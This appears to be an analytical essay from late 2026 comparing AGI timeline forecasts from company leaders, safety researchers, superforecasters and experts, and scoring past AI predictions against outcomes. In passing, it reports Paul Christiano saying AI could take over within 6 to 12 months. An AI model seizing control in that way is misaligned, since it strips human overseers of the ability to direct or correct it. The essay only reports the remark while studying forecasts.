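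Demis Hassabis made a forecast closer in time to the AI Futures Project's. In October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, or in 2028 or 2029. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so its members' median dates should be around the end of 2027 or a little later, slightly before his. This exception may be real, but it is small, and METR published its findings between the two forecasts. The group also wasn't earlier than every company leader, since Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by 2027 at the latest.

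### Other early forecasts from outside the companies

Other people outside the AI companies gave early dates after METR's report. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't work on the investigation or see the redacted material, wrote that a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She argued that researchers have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

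Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes from using more computing power for training and from finding better algorithms. If c and a are the usual contributions of computing power and algorithms to the growth rate, then doubling the total without changing c means multiplying a by some factor k:

c + k × a = 2 × (c + a), so k = 2 + c/a

If computing power normally contributes 50% to 100% as much as algorithms do, k is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

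Finding better algorithms also takes labour (L) and computing power for experiments (E). In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(L × E). If E stays on its old trend, L must grow by a factor of k², or between 4 and 9. Later discoveries are harder to make, which brings her estimate to about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. If AI that speeds up research this much also helps to build better AI, progress could accelerate further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

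Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours extended Anthropic's figures on automation and found that its Claude models would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

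Few of these forecasts are median dates. Christiano described a possibility, and Cotra gave the result of a simple extrapolation. Reporting can hide this distinction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports experts saying that superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year", which isn't a median date either. Patel's date is also no earlier than those of several company leaders.

### What critics dispute

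The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but later came to think people were revising their dates too quickly. Tadepalli's main objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with late dates accept that AI may become superhuman at AI research, but think it will then struggle in fields where data are scarce or success is hard to measure. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about that later step.

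This objection affects the group's forecast for an SAR much less than its forecast for AI that surpasses experts at virtually everything. But an SAR might find ways to collect the missing data or learn from less of it. The disagreement about Yann LeCun's views was similar, in that it depended mainly on whether automated research could supply the missing ideas.

Tadepalli also thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments are a separate use of computing power. In Cotra's model, tripling the pace of discovery requires the product of labour and experimental computing power (L × E) to grow ninefold. If experimental computing power had doubled relative to its old trend, labour would need to grow only 4.5-fold, and AI would account for less of the acceleration. If AI accounted for only 40% of the acceleration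 rather than 80%, its effect would be about 1.4 instead of 1.7.

The shape of the trend is also open to question. A forum user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that the data fitted fairly well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from building a larger model might not happen again soon, so extrapolating from it could give dates that are too early. Even on this reading, progress has sped up considerably.

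The estimate also covers only Anthropic. In October, Google reported no significant acceleration, so Anthropic may not be typical. But an SAR forecast doesn't require every company to succeed, so slower progress at Google wouldn't refute it.

### Early dates without a company to promote

The AI Futures Project has also forecast very early dates, but it doesn't sell AI models and wants companies to slow down. Commercial incentives can therefore explain only the executives' early dates. The project may have other incentives, because a group that wants a pause gets more attention if the danger seems close. For incentives to explain both groups' dates, fear of AI and hope of profit would both have to lead people to forecast earlier dates.

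Selection better explains these outsiders' forecasts, since Kokotajlo, Cotra and Christiano have all spent years working on the risks of advanced AI. The reporting is also selective, because a forecaster who read METR's report and kept the same forecast makes a less interesting story. Mowshowitz says there are many sceptics.

But selection can't easily explain why the same people moved their dates so abruptly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had been relatively cautious. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that broke existing trends. For 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. New evidence seems to have driven many of the November revisions.

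In LEAP's comparison, the 76 industry respondents didn't stand out from the economists. They would have been expected to if the industry mainly attracted people who expected rapid progress. This suggests that selection into AI jobs may also be weaker than it looks from the leaders' forecasts, though it could still be strong among the few people who found or run frontier companies.

### Did the outsiders learn what insiders already knew?

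METR's investigation comes close to a direct test of the private information explanation. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. After seeing Anthropic's internal data, most of those who worked on the assessment concluded that progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic hadn't hired them for their optimism and didn't pay METR for the work, so access to the data is the most likely reason they changed their minds. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

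The unreleased models also gave insiders information that outsiders lacked. Adding these models to the graph makes it much harder to argue that Mythos brought a one-time jump but no lasting acceleration, as someone could from the public models alone.

When METR published its conclusions, other outsiders moved their dates earlier, as the private information explanation predicts, although they didn't see most of the underlying evidence. Mowshowitz points out that people at the companies had already been saying publicly that AI was accelerating their research. The change in November was partly that the claim became more credible, because outsiders had less reason to discount it from METR than from a company raising money. Private information and suspicion of incentives may therefore both have contributed to the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

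This still can't explain why leaders gave early dates in the first place. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. METR's faster period began only around October 2025, so he can't have based his forecast on evidence of that acceleration. He may have had other private evidence, or he may have been more optimistic about how far existing methods would go.

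If Anthropic released the redacted evidence, it could help settle the question. If sceptics such as Tadepalli then moved their dates close to the AI Futures Project's, the earlier gap would seem to come mostly from a difference in information. If the two sides still disagreed by many years after seeing everything, their prior views about AI would be the better explanation.

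## Have the forecasters who break the order been more accurate?

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in 2047 yet, but the same groups have made many other forecasts about AI that can be checked now. On these, the exceptions who expect AGI late have mostly been less accurate than the people they disagreed with. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, and Yann LeCun was wrong about some of what language models would learn to do. *AI 2027*, which was written by outsiders, predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was closer than most experts were.

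### Superforecasters and experts since 2022

Superforecasters gave later dates than experts in the XPT, a 2022 tournament in which participants answered 172 questions, some of them about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI tests.

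| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI's performance at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, surprised both groups most. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

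Experts therefore did better on AI, but it is less obvious how much better. One way to measure it is to divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should then be between about 71% and 98% sure that the experts understood AI progress better, and probably nearer 71%. The higher figure treats the four results as independent, but the same general improvement in language models raised all four scores. The lower figure counts them as a single surprise, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

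The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts seem to have generally expected faster progress in their own technologies than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

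Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result counts against the view that careful judgement improves on extending a trend.

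### Todd's comparison

Todd made a broader comparison in October 2026, covering about 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

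Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, where Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority were far more conservative than company leaders' statements about superintelligence.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Software tasks that AI completes with 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
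| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, was the worst of these. Experts expected AI to need about five years to reach 75%, and it passed that score in little more than one. Todd did no better. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and thought himself more bullish than most, but AI had reached 40% a year before that. (His description is hard to square with the experts' other median, 55% by 2027, unless most of them expected a big jump in 2027.)

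People with a particular interest in AI made the same mistake earlier. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a public survey about what AI would do by the end of 2025. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath in December 2024, already exceeding the median forecast from people who answered before o3 was announced.

The forecasts about software tasks are more recent, and they became outdated even faster. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert about an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that was already within the range of the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year. Todd had forecast six hours and thought in October that this was on track.

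#### Why the forecasts were too low

AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, which made those forecasts wrong. Other forecasters may well have made the same mistake. Hedging was reasonable at the time, since a forecast based entirely on the new trend would have been badly wrong if that trend had ended.

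The other error was to extrapolate test scores in a straight line. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has roughly doubled its odds of solving a problem. An equally large improvement would take a model from 10% to about 20%, not 12%. Forecasters who add percentage points instead of multiplying odds will expect slow progress early on and miss the steep middle part of the curve.

Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts improved. The superforecasters had also moved their dates a long way by spring 2026, so their poor results from 2022 count against the dates they gave then, but not necessarily against their newer ones.

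#### How far to trust the ranking

Todd is a LEAP panellist, so he was partly grading his own work. He was also defending his March 2025 article, which argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His finding that almost everyone had predicted progress that was too slow helps that argument. But he reports his own misses in detail, and most of the outcomes are public numbers that anyone can check.

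The verdict on company leaders is the least certain, because they make forecasts whenever they like, while LEAP panellists all answered the same questions. Whoever grades the leaders has to decide which of their remarks count as forecasts, and a different selection could easily make them look better or worse.

#### AI 2027 as a benchmark

*AI 2027* is easier to score because it contains many dated numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on these measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed a year after publication would have taken about 18 months:

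12 / 0.65 ≈ 18 months

In July they raised the preliminary estimate to about 75%. This estimate also depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories of predictions had already given 75% in February, though they considered that a worse measure.

So the scenario was too fast, although Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts. It was too cautious about money, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its authors should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%, because 2027 was their most likely year rather than their median.

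Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and nobody can yet score their group's November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### A famous problem, 28 years early

AI researchers made the forecast that missed by the most years. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the December 2024 round of ESPAI, in which the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054.

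On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and announced the next day that all the steps were valid. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) and The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) covered the result on 23 November.

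In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

Alpöge worked with Claude, whereas the survey item was about AI solving such a problem, so a strict judge might object. His involvement could matter if he supplied the main ideas, but it would be a strange reason to keep the date at 2054, especially after AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October.

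A median of 2054 doesn't mean that researchers thought a solution by 2026 impossible. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply a chance within the first two years of

1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%

Events with a 4.5% chance do happen. Researchers surely expected AI to improve over time, so they would have put less than 4.5% on the first two years and more on later ones.

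LEAP asked a slightly easier version in 2025, in which AI only had to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The experts' median was a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so superforecasters were no more cautious than the experts on this question. Todd, who expects AGI relatively early, gave only 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

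Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, called it "pure fantasy".

The results in mathematics also removed a common reason for doubting that AI could do other intellectual work. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he used to think language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights, but that he gave up this view after they began to solve important open problems. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own forecasting test. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't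 compete with the best people on social and political questions.

### What LeCun, Amodei and Musk got wrong

LeCun's main claims about language models are hard to score because they are about what the models will never do, so they have no deadline. Some of his specific examples have fared badly. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would not learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were soon able to answer questions like this. He could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove the model has any picture of the table, but then the example would no longer test his claim.

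AI agents allow a clearer comparison, because leaders were wrong about them in both directions. Sam Altman forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions about AI, counts as a miss. In January 2025, LeCun said widespread use of agents was 10 to 15 years away. By November 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using several workdays of agent effort for each day of their own. Altman's forecast seems to have been about a year too early, at least for software and research, and LeCun's many years too late. However, LeCun may have meant agents that can handle everyday life as well as code, which are still some way off.

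Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss too. In September 2026, 18 months after the prediction, 91% of code changes at Google DeepMind had heavy AI involvement. Heavy involvement isn't quite the same as AI writing the code, and one leading AI lab doesn't represent all programmers. But the timing fits Todd's rule that what leaders expect in six months takes up to 18.

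Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was a clearer failure, and he then postponed the date by a year. Someone who always says "next year" will eventually be right if the event ever happens, so a fair score has to include all the years in which the forecast was wrong.

LeCun has a better record on this kind of claim. He said in January 2026 that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within the next year, and he is very probably right. He was also right in the limited sense that companies no longer rely on predicting text alone. His mistakes have mostly been about what language models could do, whereas Amodei and Musk have mostly misjudged how soon AI would do everything else.

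Only one of the five settled predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger came true, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The other four include the old claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its totals don't measure how good forecasts are in general. Its editors are also anonymous, so its verdicts are best used as a guide to what to check.

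### Faster tests, ordinary economy

Most of the results so far come from mathematics, programming and exams, where AI has improved fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether these abilities will carry over to other fields. It also points out that the software tasks in METR's test leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as incomplete information, limited resources and coordination with others. A group could greatly underestimate AI's progress on FrontierMath and still correctly predict when AI will be able to run a building site.

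Economic forecasts partly support this objection. Most groups correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd agreed, writing that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Anyone who had predicted economic effects from the benchmark results would have been less accurate than the sceptics.

Revenue is also an economic measure, and superforecasters' forecasts of it were too low. The two findings are compatible because AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. Annual revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, so it could double several times before it noticeably affected the growth figures.

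Forecasts of AI use at work fall between the two. The panel's forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 was too low, but not extremely so, as Todd gives 5.7% for that year. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, about three times Todd's figure. Nothing so far suggests that the 2030 forecast is very wrong.

Economic results are a rather slow test of who is right about AGI, because growth can lag years behind capabilities. Little growth in 2026 is compatible with AGI in 2028. It is stronger evidence against Amodei's warning about unemployment, although the period that forecast covers has not ended.

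### Skill, or luck with a fast period?

Suppose one forecaster always expects AI to improve at twice its past rate, and another always expects the past rate to continue. The first will be more accurate on nearly every question during a few fast years, and less accurate on nearly every question during a few slow ones. Neither has shown any ability to predict which kind of period is coming.

It is hard to tell from the record since 2022 whether these forecasters are skilled or just bullish, because almost all of it comes from one period of fast progress. Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much when the same models drive all the scores. The climate questions are useful here because they show how people with high expectations did when a technology moved slowly.

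Some of the evidence does suggest skill. Todd didn't overestimate the effects on GDP and jobs, as a forecaster who was merely bullish would have. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, so its relative success didn't come simply from making the most aggressive predictions. Musk made the most extreme forecasts of anyone discussed here, but he doesn't have the best record.

Forecasting platforms have been tested on a much wider range of subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, so those given a 30% chance, for example, happened roughly 30% of the time. But the study found consistent errors in some of the most consequential areas, and its forecasts covered periods of hours to years.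 Good results on ordinary questions only mildly support a median date of 2033 or 2030 for AGI, which would be unprecedented.

#### From the next year to the next few decades

A forecaster's error about near-term progress affects their AGI date only if both forecasts depend on the same assumption. In 2022 the XPT superforecasters had a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, 38 years away. If all the necessary progress were twice as fast as they assumed, the wait would halve and the date would move to 2041. But if they chose 2060 because they thought the last few abilities would take decades however well AI did on exams, even a very large error about exam results might leave the date almost unchanged.

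The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The tournament data therefore don't show that near-term accuracy is a good guide to long-range views. However, the comparison used estimates of risk rather than AGI dates, and the accuracy scores mixed AI with climate, weapons and other subjects, so accuracy on AI in particular could still be linked to AGI dates.

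The next large set of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times as much as the experts did (99% against 91%), which would be hardly any evidence that their later dates were better.
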